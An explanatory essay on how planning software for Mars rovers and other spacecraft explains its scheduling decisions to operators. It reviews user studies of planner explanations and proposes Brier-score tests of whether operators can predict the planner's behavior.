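Conflicts and altered models are awkward to read, so researchers have started using language models to translate them into ordinary language. *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which users can also type their questions in ordinary language. In the 2026 version, one copy of a language model suggests questions and another turns the user's question into a formal query. A conventional program then computes the conflicts and corrections, and a third copy of the language model words the answer.

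If the scientist types "How can I get my rock reading back?", the language model has to recognize the type of question and match "my rock reading" to the right wish. The conflict program then returns two possible corrections, dropping the early finish or dropping the mosaic. The language model only puts this result into words, perhaps as "You could let the drive finish later, or give up the cliff mosaic."

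Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the language model had translated 91 correctly, with both the type of question and its subject right. Most of the errors were either needless requests for clarification or questions that needed a new calculation but were sent straight to the component that words the answers. The interface shows users how their question was interpreted, which gives them a chance to catch a mistake.

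They did not measure whether the wording of the answers was correct, and mistakes in it could be harder to notice. Suppose the language model shortens the conflict among the early finish, the mosaic and the reading to "the reading conflicts with the mosaic". This sounds reasonable, but the two observations are compatible if the drive finishes later. A team that believed it might give up an observation it could have kept. The language model could also add a plausible reason that nothing in the calculation supports, for instance that the arm can't move while the mast is turning.

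Longer answers make the problem worse. With 224 conflicts, the language model has to select which ones to mention, and leaving one out can change the advice. Khan proposes a rule that any system that puts an explanation into words may rephrase or reorder it but must not add claims. A program could partly enforce this by translating the finished sentence back into a set of wishes and comparing that set with the original one. A mission could also show the conflict next to the sentence so that operators could check one against the other.

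Fouilhé and colleagues keep the planning in conventional software because they consider language models unreliable at complex planning. That argument has become weaker, since they used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed, and Claude models had already planned drives for Perseverance in December 2025. But there is another reason to keep planning separate from the language model. If Copilot drops an activity, the explanation has to describe what Copilot did, and even a language model that plans well would need Copilot's record or a rerun to do that.

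### Explaining a planner that never backtracks

Perseverance's planner has the same limitation as the invented one, which changes what each of these methods can offer.

Replanning with an alternative is the easiest method to add. An operator can change a time window or the priority order, run Copilot again and compare the results, and a single run takes little time. The rerun helps an operator predict the planner's behavior because it shows what this planner would do, including its mistakes. It's a poor basis for telling a scientist that an observation was impossible, since a limited planner can miss a workable plan. Like any ground forecast, it also may not match what happens on Mars.

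Goal conflicts can show whether an activity was dropped because of the planner's method. If the activity is compatible with everything in the plan, the operator can look for a better priority order; otherwise, the team has to decide what to give up. Crosscheck can't make this distinction because it takes the priority order as given. But to find goal conflicts, a mission would need a second solver that searches all the possibilities, with an accurate model of heating, energy and sleep. Building one and keeping it consistent with the flight software would take a lot of work, and an error in its model could send operators looking for a plan that doesn't exist.

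Standard model reconciliation suits such a planner poorly because it assumes that the plan is the best one under the planner's own model. The original three-activity plan was not. Even if the program corrected everything the scientist believed about the rover, the noon drive would still look better, so the scientist would also need to know how the planner works. JPL's training for operators covered this, so in a sense it reconciled many people's models at once, without a program that needed a model of each person's beliefs.

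Argumentation that compares actions moment by moment is the least useful here, because the obstacle is often an activity that comes earlier in the planner's queue but later in the day.

None of these researchers reports that spacecraft operators have used their method in daily work. Khan names studies with mission operators as future work. Khan also cites a 2023 paper in which JPL researchers used explainable scheduling to help design a group of Earth-observing satellites, when there was not yet a spacecraft to operate. Crosscheck remains the clearest case of a planner explanation that a mission has given its operators. With both MAPGEN and Copilot, operators could also compare plans by hand, if they thought of the right alternative to try.

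## Do planner explanations help people in controlled experiments?

Researchers have tested several kinds of planner explanation on students and online workers, who are much easier to recruit than mission operators. Many of the results look encouraging, but the experiments measured different things, and an explanation can succeed on one measure and fail on another.

People may like an explanation, which researchers measure by asking them to rate it. They may trust the planner more, which is usually also measured by a rating. They may do the task better, for instance by building a better plan or spotting a bad one. Or they may improve at forward prediction, which means saying beforehand what the planner will do. Researchers check these predictions against what the planner does.

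In the invented rover example, the planner dropped a rock reading because a mosaic filled the only hour before the drive. Suppose a program explains this to the scientist and suggests starting the drive at noon. The scientist makes the change, and the rover does all three activities. The scientist now has a better plan, rates the explanation as helpful and trusts the planner more.

The next sol includes two one-hour jobs for the rover's arm. The planner will consider a calibration first, which may run at any time between 10:00 and 13:00, and then a soil measurement, which has to run between 10:00 and 11:00. The scientist sees that both fit and predicts that the measurement will run at 10:00 and the calibration at 11:00. Instead, the planner schedules the calibration at 10:00, the earliest time allowed, and drops the measurement. The previous day's explanation was correct and useful, but the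 scientist didn't learn from it that this planner never reserves time for activities it hasn't considered yet.

### When people ask for an explanation

Some early experiments grew out of work on Mars Express, a European Space Agency (ESA) spacecraft that reached Mars in late 2003. The spacecraft can point its instruments at Mars or its antenna at Earth, but not both at once, so it stores its observations until it can send them. Its memory is divided into stores with fixed capacities. If a store fills up before the next download, new data overwrite old. Mission planners therefore have to decide which stores to empty and when, a job they used to do mostly by hand.

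In *User Interaction with an Automated Solver*, Cortellessa, Cesta and colleagues (2004) describe MEXAR, a program they built to plan these downloads. They expected mission planners to be skeptical of a black box, so they followed what they called the "glass box" principle. MEXAR showed observations and downloads on timelines and graphed how full each store would get. Users could choose the algorithm that produced the first solution, then run another to improve it.

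Its successor, MEXAR2, predicts which data the spacecraft might lose to memory conflicts and adjusts the downloads to prevent this, according to ESA's *Artificial intelligence boosts science from Mars*. *MEXAR2 Support to Space Mission Planners*, by Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, reports that ESA's mission planners began using the tool daily in February 2005. They evidently accepted it, but that doesn't show how much the glass box contributed to their acceptance.

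Cortellessa and Cesta (2005), in *Key Issues in Interactive Problem Solving*, studied people's attitudes in an experiment with a scheduling system. Participants could leave a problem to the program or work on it with the program. Their choice depended on a combination of their expertise and the problem's difficulty. Participants asked for explanations more often after a failed attempt to solve the problem.

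This fits experience with the Mars rovers, where operators seemed to have the most trouble with activities missing from the plan. It is a good reason to explain failures first. But counting requests measures only the demand for explanations, and someone who asks about a confusing failure might still be confused after reading the answer.

### Judging a plan

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a 2018 study from Arizona State University, tested whether people could use the explanations they received. The 27 participants played a game in which they supervised a robot in a damaged building. They had an old map, while the robot knew which paths the rubble had blocked or opened. On each of 12 maps, the robot proposed a route, and the participant had to say whether it was the best route or just one that would work. The explanations were corrections to the participant's map.

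Participants gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points for each explanation they requested and could skip a map without losing any. Because a right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, an explanation was worth requesting if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. This may be why participants asked for one about a third of the time even when the robot's route was the best on their own map.

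The explanations came in three versions. One listed every difference between the two maps, another listed the fewest corrections needed to show that the route was the best, and the third covered only the paths the robot would take. The third version always showed that the route would work, but on some maps it couldn't show that no other route was better.

Participants who asked for an explanation mostly gave the right answer. They could also tell when an explanation showed only that a route would work, not that it was the best. This is the study's most persuasive result, because people who simply believed the robot would probably have called every route the best. Most participants also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

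The result for trust is weaker because every participant could get explanations. Trust might have grown anyway as people got used to the game, especially since the robot never proposed an impossible route. The paper also gives rates based on 447 judgments, but there would be only 324 if 27 people each judged 12 maps.

Even if the results are right, the task was easier than understanding a planner. The explanations supplied facts about the building that the participants lacked. Nobody asked the participants to draw the robot's route on a new map before they saw the route, which would have tested forward prediction.

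The same researchers had 22 people take the robot's place and explain routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Participants who could write as much as they liked usually marked every difference between the maps. When asked to give as little information as necessary, most marked only the corrections that showed the route was the best. Some also added notes comparing the route with alternatives, apparently because they felt that corrections alone weren't enough.

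*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found a clearer gap between how much people trusted a planner and how accurately they judged its plans. In this experiment, people evaluated plans from a language model, and they judged the plans more accurately when the plans came with explanations. When the planner could refine its plans, people trusted it more but did not judge the plans significantly more accurately. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted the planner too much in some situations.

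A similar problem could arise on a mission if operators approved a plan because the software seemed to have checked its own work. The explanations did better in this respect, but the researchers wrote them by hand, and a program might not produce equally good ones. Trust depended most on whether the plans were correct. Explanations made little difference when the planner was less accurate, which is reassuring because a good explanation shouldn't make people trust a bad planner.

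### Building a better plan

*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations of conflicts between goals improve people's plans. It compared online workers who had the explanations with others who didn't.

Each goal was worth a certain number of points, and no plan could achieve them all. A worker picked some goals, and the planner either produced a plan or reported that none existed. Workers in one group could then ask why the plan left out a goal, and the program showed them what they would have to give up to include it. The other workers had to discover the conflicts by trying different combinations. Everyone had up to 30 minutes and could earn a bonus for a better plan.

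The researchers used three problems. They collected 100 completed runs for each, half of them with explanations:

| Problem | Conflicts among the goals | Scores with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A parent's afternoon | 25 | Significantly higher throughout |
| Package deliveries | 37 | Significantly higher from 15 minutes onward |
| Mars rover | 102 | No significant difference |

The Mars rover problem most resembled mission planning because it combined limited resources with time windows for sending data. Workers with explanations made faster progress at first, but those without them caught up. By the end, the average scores were so close that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 88 percent of the time.

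But the workers rated the explanations about equally helpful on all three problems, averaging around 6 out of 7. From the ratings alone, the researchers would have concluded that the explanations worked as well for the rover problem as for the problem about the parent's afternoon.

The successes on the other two problems may also be somewhat overstated. Eifler and colleagues removed workers in the explanation group who never asked a question, but had no equivalent way to screen the other group. Suppose that explanations had no effect, and that in both groups a fifth of the workers made little effort and scored 0.4 while the rest scored 0.7. The group without explanations would average 0.64. Removing all the low-effort workers from the explanation group would raise its average to 0.70, so explanations would appear to have helped.

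The researchers reduced this risk by removing people from either group who hadn't taken the study seriously, and the bias may have been small. But any bias would have made explanations look better, so it can't account for the disappointing result on the rover problem.

Eifler and colleagues think inexperience with the tool may have hurt people's performance on that problem. Among workers with explanations, those who had taken part in an earlier problem generally did better than newcomers. When only returning workers were compared, the gap in favor of explanations was larger but still not statistically significant. These comparisons involved fewer people, and the workers who chose to come back may have been better at the task to begin with.

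Where scores did improve, workers had probably learned which goals could be achieved together. They couldn't tell from that which of several possible plans the planner would choose, and Perseverance operators need to know both.

The experiment could have tested prediction by asking workers, each time they picked a set of goals, whether they expected the planner to find a plan. Their accuracy would have shown whether explanations taught them to recognize conflicts in advance, and the question would have added little time.

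Fouilhé and colleagues later tested whether such explanations would help people more if they could ask about them in ordinary language. They gave 131 online workers 15 minutes to work on a larger version of the parent's afternoon problem. Of these, 66 chatted with a language model, and 65 chose questions from a fixed list and received standard answers.

The workers who used the chat found their explanations significantly more helpful for improving the plan and making the task easier. But their plans scored an average of 20.8 out of 27, compared with 20.5 for the other group. Ten workers with the chat and nine with the list found the best possible plan. The experiment rules out a large improvement in scores from the chat, but not a small one. Scores varied widely within each group, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 points in favor of the list to 1.8 in favor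 of the chat.

Workers who used the chat asked an average of 11 questions, half as many as the other group, because the language model could turn one question into several queries. For example, a worker could ask whether any more goals would fit instead of checking each goal separately. Both groups still took about 14 minutes.

Workers who asked the chat more questions tended to make better plans, but the number of questions accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat benefits those who use it most. Motivation may also play a part, since more motivated workers may have both asked more questions and planned better. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because motivated workers in the other group should have shown the same pattern, and they didn't.

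Workers chose 62 percent of their questions from buttons with suggestions, which the researchers had added because people in a pilot study struggled to think of questions. Half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer. An operator on a short shift might well behave the same way, in which case a few well-chosen questions could be more useful than the freedom to ask anything.

The experiment had no group without explanations. Fouilhé and colleagues considered one unnecessary because the 2022 study had already found a benefit, and they reused the kind of problem on which that benefit was clearest. Their workers saw only which goals a plan achieved, not the plan itself. Mission operators work from a timeline, where they can notice things that nobody thought to list as a goal.

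### Predicting what an algorithm will do

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, scored 1,250 people on forward prediction, though the algorithms ranked social media posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts ordered by one of 25 algorithms but wasn't told how the algorithm worked. Participants then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher.

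Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm's rankings well only if three conditions were met: people recognize the concept behind the ranking, the concept holds together as one idea, and the algorithm applies it much as they would. Participants predicted most accurately when an algorithm met all three conditions, even if it used a large language model. When it failed any of them, participants did little better than guessing. Some algorithms that only counted words were hard to predict.

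The experiment shows that participants could often work out from examples, without any explanation, what criteria the algorithm used to rank posts. Once they had done so, it isn't surprising that they could predict an algorithm that ranks posts the way they would themselves. The experiment also shows that simple code doesn't guarantee predictable behavior.

If the same conditions apply to planners, they would explain why the Onboard Planner's early starts were easier to learn than its heating rules. "Start as early as possible" is a single familiar idea, and the planner applies it literally. The heating rules don't add up to a single idea that an operator could recognize from a few schedules, and the planner doesn't handle heating as a person would.

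Training can help with some of this by teaching operators a new concept. An explanation of why the planner dropped one activity is less likely to help unless it also mentions the general rule behind the decision.

The experiment is also a useful model for testing operators. Participants chose between two posts, so guessing would be right about half the time, and the researchers could tell whether participants had learned anything. Nearly all optional activities on Perseverance run, so a test there would need a similar balance of activities that ran and activities that didn't. Otherwise, participants could score well by always answering that an activity ran.

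### From online workers to mission operators

None of the planner experiments described here scored people on predicting the planner's next decision:

| Study | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cortellessa and Cesta | Requests for explanations | More requests after failures |
| *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* | Judging plans, liking, trust | Mostly correct judgments and favorable ratings, but no group without explanations |
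| Eifler and colleagues | Building plans, liking | Better plans on two of three problems; similar ratings on all three |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Building plans, liking | Chat rated more helpful than fixed questions, but no significant difference in plans |
| *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* | Judging plans, trust | Explanations improved judgments; refinement increased trust but not accuracy |
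| Popowski and colleagues | Forward prediction of social media rankings | Accurate when an algorithm met all three conditions; close to guessing otherwise |

These effects would probably differ in size for trained operators. An online worker who has just read a description of a problem may have trouble with its basic rules. When Eifler and colleagues asked the workers who got no explanations what they would have liked to know, about one in seven suggestions concerned such rules, for instance whether a truck could return the way it came. Operators already know the equivalent facts about their rover. A list of conflicts might therefore help them less, because they already know most of the conflicts, or more, because they can use the list without first learning the problem.

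Years of practice could also make explanations more or less useful. People who use one planner for years have time to learn its vocabulary and recognize when an explanation leaves something out, but they may also stop reading explanations that are nearly always routine. We can't tell which would happen from experiments in which workers used a tool for half an hour or came back for two more sessions.

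The experiments also simplified what counts as a good plan. Eifler and colleagues assigned each goal a fixed number of points and gave this information to the worker but not the planner. MAPGEN's users likewise had preferences they couldn't express in the planner's model. But each worker had only one score to improve, whereas mission operators have to settle disagreements about what matters and defend the result to the people who lose observations. An explanation could help operators do this even if it didn't improve the plan.

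The difference between participants' ratings and their results is more likely to carry over to mission operators. Professionals can also find an explanation helpful when it doesn't improve their decisions, and a mission that evaluated its tools only by asking operators for their opinions couldn't detect this. The rover problem is a particular reason for caution, since it was the closest of the three to mission work and the one on which explanations produced no clear benefit.

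Unlike most of these participants, operators also receive data from the rover after each plan that show what the planner did. They can therefore learn something about how the planner typically behaves from examples, much as Popowski and colleagues' participants did. To find out what explanations add, researchers would have to compare operators who receive them with operators who have seen just as many schedules but no explanations.

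## Have mission operators been tested on predicting their planner?

Since at least 2006, NASA developers have wanted to test planner explanations on their intended users. Bresina and Morris hoped their explanations would help the people who planned for Spirit and Opportunity use MAPGEN more effectively, and thought a user study would be the ideal way to find out. But very few people did that job, and they were busy running the two rovers.

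Crosscheck's developers went further by holding weekly sessions while they built the tool, in which science planners made plans, had Copilot assign the times, and used Crosscheck to diagnose the failures. Agrawal and colleagues found that the notes were usually enough, but they don't report how many diagnoses were right or wrong, and they had no group that diagnosed the same failures without Crosscheck. People who came every week also got practice with Copilot, which may explain some of their success.

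Users found some of the terms unfamiliar and needed background on how Copilot works, and Agrawal and colleagues expected newcomers to need in-depth training. They still concluded that Crosscheck helps people build a model of how the scheduler behaves. If it does, Crosscheck users should predict the scheduler's behavior better than people who have only seen its schedules. This could have been tested in the weekly sessions by asking the planners, before each Copilot run, which activities they thought would fail.

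### A simulated tour of Neptune

JPL's most extensive work with operators concerned a hypothetical spacecraft. In a project scheduled for fiscal years 2020 to 2023, JPL built on COCPIT, Copilot and Crosscheck to study how people on the ground would work with onboard planners on future missions. The test case was an orbiter making repeated flybys of Neptune's moon Triton, too far from Earth for operators to intervene during a flyby.

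Castano and colleagues ran the project's first user study with six people over three days. Four worked on JPL flight projects, and the other two belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario. The tools were click-through mockups, which a facilitator operated at the participants' request.

The participants learned that the spacecraft had spotted an unexpected plume on Triton. They planned for it to photograph the plume on the next flyby only if its software found that the plume was still there. In the simulated flyby the plume was there, but the camera reset partway through. Of the features in the plan from the start, the spacecraft photographed only the one with lower priority. The participants then had to work out from the data what had happened.

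This would have been a good moment to test forward prediction by telling participants about the reset and asking which pictures they expected before showing them the data. Instead, the researchers used the surprise to explore whether operators trusted the system, and looked for themes in transcripts and participants' journals.

Some of those themes are useful for designing a test. The tools used 10,000 simulated flybys to estimate the chance of each outcome. One scientist noticed a 2 percent chance of photographing all three plumes, which earlier, rougher predictions had not shown. The scientist worried that a team could spend a month arguing about which plume to give up, only to find that it might get them all. Another scientist's observation went from almost certain to 70 percent likely when a colleague added a new one, and the scientist felt that the change had compromised it. All the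 probabilities in this study came from the simulations, but the participants clearly took them seriously, so it seems reasonable to ask operators to state some of their own.

*Operations for Autonomy* (Verma, Ingham and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, more demanding simulation in which eight JPL scientists and operators worked through two flybys with several anomalies to investigate. The researchers gave the spacecraft competing goals and conflicting instruments so that some of its scheduling decisions would be hard to guess. *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Chien and colleagues, 2022) covers the planning half of the project. Both groups report that the tools supported the necessary tasks and helped users gain trust in the system.

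Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) summarize two years of this work in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*. For planning, the team designed tools for entering goals, describing how much conditions might vary, and exploring simulated outcomes. For returned data, a Plan Reconstruction tool compared what the spacecraft had done with the most similar simulations. The team tested mockups in a multi-day exercise, probably the one with eight participants, and concluded that operators could "confidently interpret the autonomy's decisions".

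The paper doesn't report how many of those confident interpretations were correct, or how operators would have done with conventional tools. In laboratory experiments, people's trust in a planner has sometimes grown without their judgments improving, so measuring trust and confidence can't replace measuring accuracy.

The early studies also found that operations went much more smoothly when the team included an "autonomy engineer", someone who knew both the planner and traditional operations. JPL had a similar experience with the Onboard Planner chair on Perseverance. A good team result might therefore mostly reflect one specialist's knowledge, so a prediction test should score people individually.

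### From mockups to working tools

The project later developed Downlink Inspector, which explains why the planner scheduled a task at a particular time. According to Rossi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Operations for Autonomy*, it displays the task's priority, the order in which the planner scheduled everything, and the times each constraint allowed. Crosscheck's notes cover failures, but an operator who wants to predict start times also needs to understand successful placements. Rossi and colleagues list Downlink Inspector's features but report no test results. They also found that "why" meant different things to people in different roles, so an explanation that helps a power engineer may not help a scientist.

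One of the planning tools was used on a real project, CADRE, which was preparing a team of small rovers for the Moon. *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Chien and colleagues, 2023) reports, as qualitative results, that the tool was easy to use and drastically reduced the time needed to describe goals to the planner.

A follow-up study scored predictions made by a computer rather than by operators. Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano (2024) simulated the Neptune tour many times, treated one run as the real flight, and calculated how closely the others matched it. They wrote that operators can't predict which path such a spacecraft will take. That is fair if "path" means the exact sequence of events, because so many sequences are possible. But operators might still be able to estimate accurately how likely a single activity is, which the study didn't test.

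None of these studies scored operators on their predictions of the planner. All were NASA projects, so ESA or DLR, the German Aerospace Center, may have run such a test.

### Why operators are hard to test

Perseverance has more potential participants than MAPGEN had, but their time is still scarce. Waldram notes that the August 2023 rehearsal required staff to plan on days they would normally have had off, and that Mars missions rarely if ever attempt such an exercise while operating a rover.

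The software also keeps changing. An operator who had learned to predict the Onboard Planner when it had to keep activities in order could have predicted it poorly once it could rearrange them. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the test after a major update or limit the test to rules that hadn't changed.

JPL introduced the training and new tools to nearly everyone at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. Researchers could create one by taking Crosscheck away from some shifts, but a mission would be right to refuse, because those shifts might lose observations that a simple repair would have saved.

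An operator who understands the planner perfectly still can't know how long tomorrow's drive will take. If the drive runs long and the planner drops an image, the operator's prediction will be wrong even though they understood the planner.

Most of these problems are manageable if the test uses past plans and takes place outside operators' shifts. Then no observations are at risk, all participants are tested on the same version of the software, and the researchers can tell them how long the drive took.

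### Scoring a prediction

In such a test, the operator would see a plan and the rover's state at one moment. For each of a few activities, the operator would estimate the chance that it will run and, if it does, when it will start. The researchers would check these predictions against the data that the rover sent back, using sols that the operator hadn't worked on.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade stated probabilities. It is the average squared difference between each probability and what happened:

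Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the stated chance that activity i will run, and oᵢ is 1 if it ran and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An operator who gives an activity a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it runs and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Ordinary plans would be a poor test because nearly every activity in them runs. Perseverance's developers report that 96 percent of optional activities run, so an operator who always said "it will certainly run" would score 0.04.

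A better operator would have little chance to stand out. Suppose one can recognize half of the activities that won't run, and gives accurate odds for the rest. The table compares this operator with two who know nothing about individual activities, on ordinary plans and on a set of cases in which only half the activities ran:

| Operator's method | Ordinary plans, 96% run | Selected cases, 50% run |
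|---|---|---|
| Always says 100% | 0.040 | 0.500 |
| Always gives the overall rate | 0.038 | 0.250 |
| Recognizes half the failures | 0.020 | 0.167 |

On ordinary plans, an operator who recognizes half the failures scores only about 0.02 better than one who always gives the overall rate. On the selected cases, the improvement is more than four times as large. The selected cases also save time, because 40 of them include 20 activities that didn't run, and an operator would have to go through about 500 activities from ordinary plans to see that many.

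The mission should have enough cases to choose from. If the 7,810 activities the rover had carried out by January 2025 were 96 percent of the total, about 325 others didn't run. The researchers would have to tell participants that roughly half of the selected activities ran. Otherwise, experienced operators would assume the usual rate and do badly for a reason unrelated to the planner.

Operators could also score well on start times by always guessing the earliest allowed time, because the planner usually starts an activity as early as its window allows. The test should therefore include activities that started later, for instance because of a preheat or another activity. The researchers could compare each operator's average error in minutes with the average error from always guessing the earliest time.

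### Changing the plan

The operator should study one schedule, with or without an explanation, and then predict what the planner will do with a changed version of the plan. If the operator had to predict that same schedule, the explanation would give away the answers. Because the rover never ran the changed version, engineers would have to get the answer by running the planner's code on the ground.

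The invented plan used earlier to illustrate Crosscheck would work well. In it, an arm calibration at 10:00 left no free hour for an arm measurement that had to fit between 10:00 and 13:00, around a midday radio pass. After studying this plan, the operator predicts whether the measurement will run in two new versions:

- **The calibration can't start before 10:30.** The planner puts it at 10:30, which leaves no free hour, and drops the measurement.
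- **The calibration can't start before 11:00.** The planner puts it at 11:00, and the measurement runs at 10:00.

The rover could do both activities in either version. An operator who believes the planner searches for a way to fit everything in might say 90 percent both times, scoring 0.81 and 0.01, for an average of 0.41. An operator who remembers only that the measurement didn't fit last time might say 10 percent both times, which gives the same average. But an operator who has learned that the planner places the calibration as early as possible, regardless of the measurement, could say 10 percent and then 90 percent, for an average of 0.01.

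Pairs like this help distinguish operators who have learned how the planner works from those who have memorized an explanation. They also remove uncertainty about conditions on Mars, since everyone knows how long each activity takes. The test should also include archived sols, because operators ultimately need to predict what happens on the rover.

### Comparing operators with themselves

With so few operators, it would be risky to give explanations to one half and compare them with the other. Some people will be much better at prediction to begin with. Suppose explanations improve everyone's Brier score by about 0.05:

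| Operator | Without explanations | With explanations | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

If A and B happened to be in the group without explanations, that group would average 0.16. C and D, with explanations, would average 0.245, so the explanations would seem harmful. When each operator takes the test with and without explanations, the improvement is clear in every row.

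Operators can't unlearn an explanation. If they got explanations in the morning and none in the afternoon, they would still know what they had learned that morning. Reversing the order for half of them wouldn't fully solve this problem.

The researchers could avoid this problem by dividing the test by subject. Half of the operators would get explanations for cases about heating but only the schedules for cases about priority order, and the other half would get the reverse. Everyone would see the same number of schedules and spend the same time on them. If the heating cases were harder, explanations would look less useful in one group and more useful in the other, so the difference would cancel out on average. Operators might still apply what they learned about heating to priority order, which would make explanations look somewhat less useful than they are.

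Twelve operators might be enough to detect a large effect. If their improvements typically differed from the average by about 0.06, the average would have a margin of error of roughly 0.04. An average improvement of 0.05 would then be distinguishable from zero, but one of 0.02 would not.

At three minutes a case, 40 cases would take each person two hours, or 24 staff hours for the whole group. That is far less than Flight School took, so a mission could add a test of this size to its training without much trouble. A specialist would need to choose the cases and run the changed plans, which would probably take longer than the test.

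### Predictions during a real shift

A mission could also collect predictions during operations. After the team approved a plan, an operator would spend a couple of minutes estimating the odds for three activities whose outcomes looked uncertain. Perseverance averaged about 16 plans a month in its first 16 months with the Onboard Planner, so this would produce nearly 50 predictions a month.

The mission could use these predictions to evaluate its next explanation tool without taking anything away from operators. For the first few months, it could offer the new tool on a randomly chosen half of shifts and compare the scores. Some operators would work both kinds of shift and carry over what they had learned, so this comparison would isolate the tool's effect less well than the one with past plans.

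The researchers would also need to score the forecast from SSim, the simulator that operators already use, because an operator who copied it could do well without understanding the planner. The forecast would also help explain operators' mistakes. If the operator and SSim both expected an image that was never taken, something unexpected probably happened on Mars. If SSim correctly left the image out but the operator still expected it, the operator is more likely to have misunderstood the planner.
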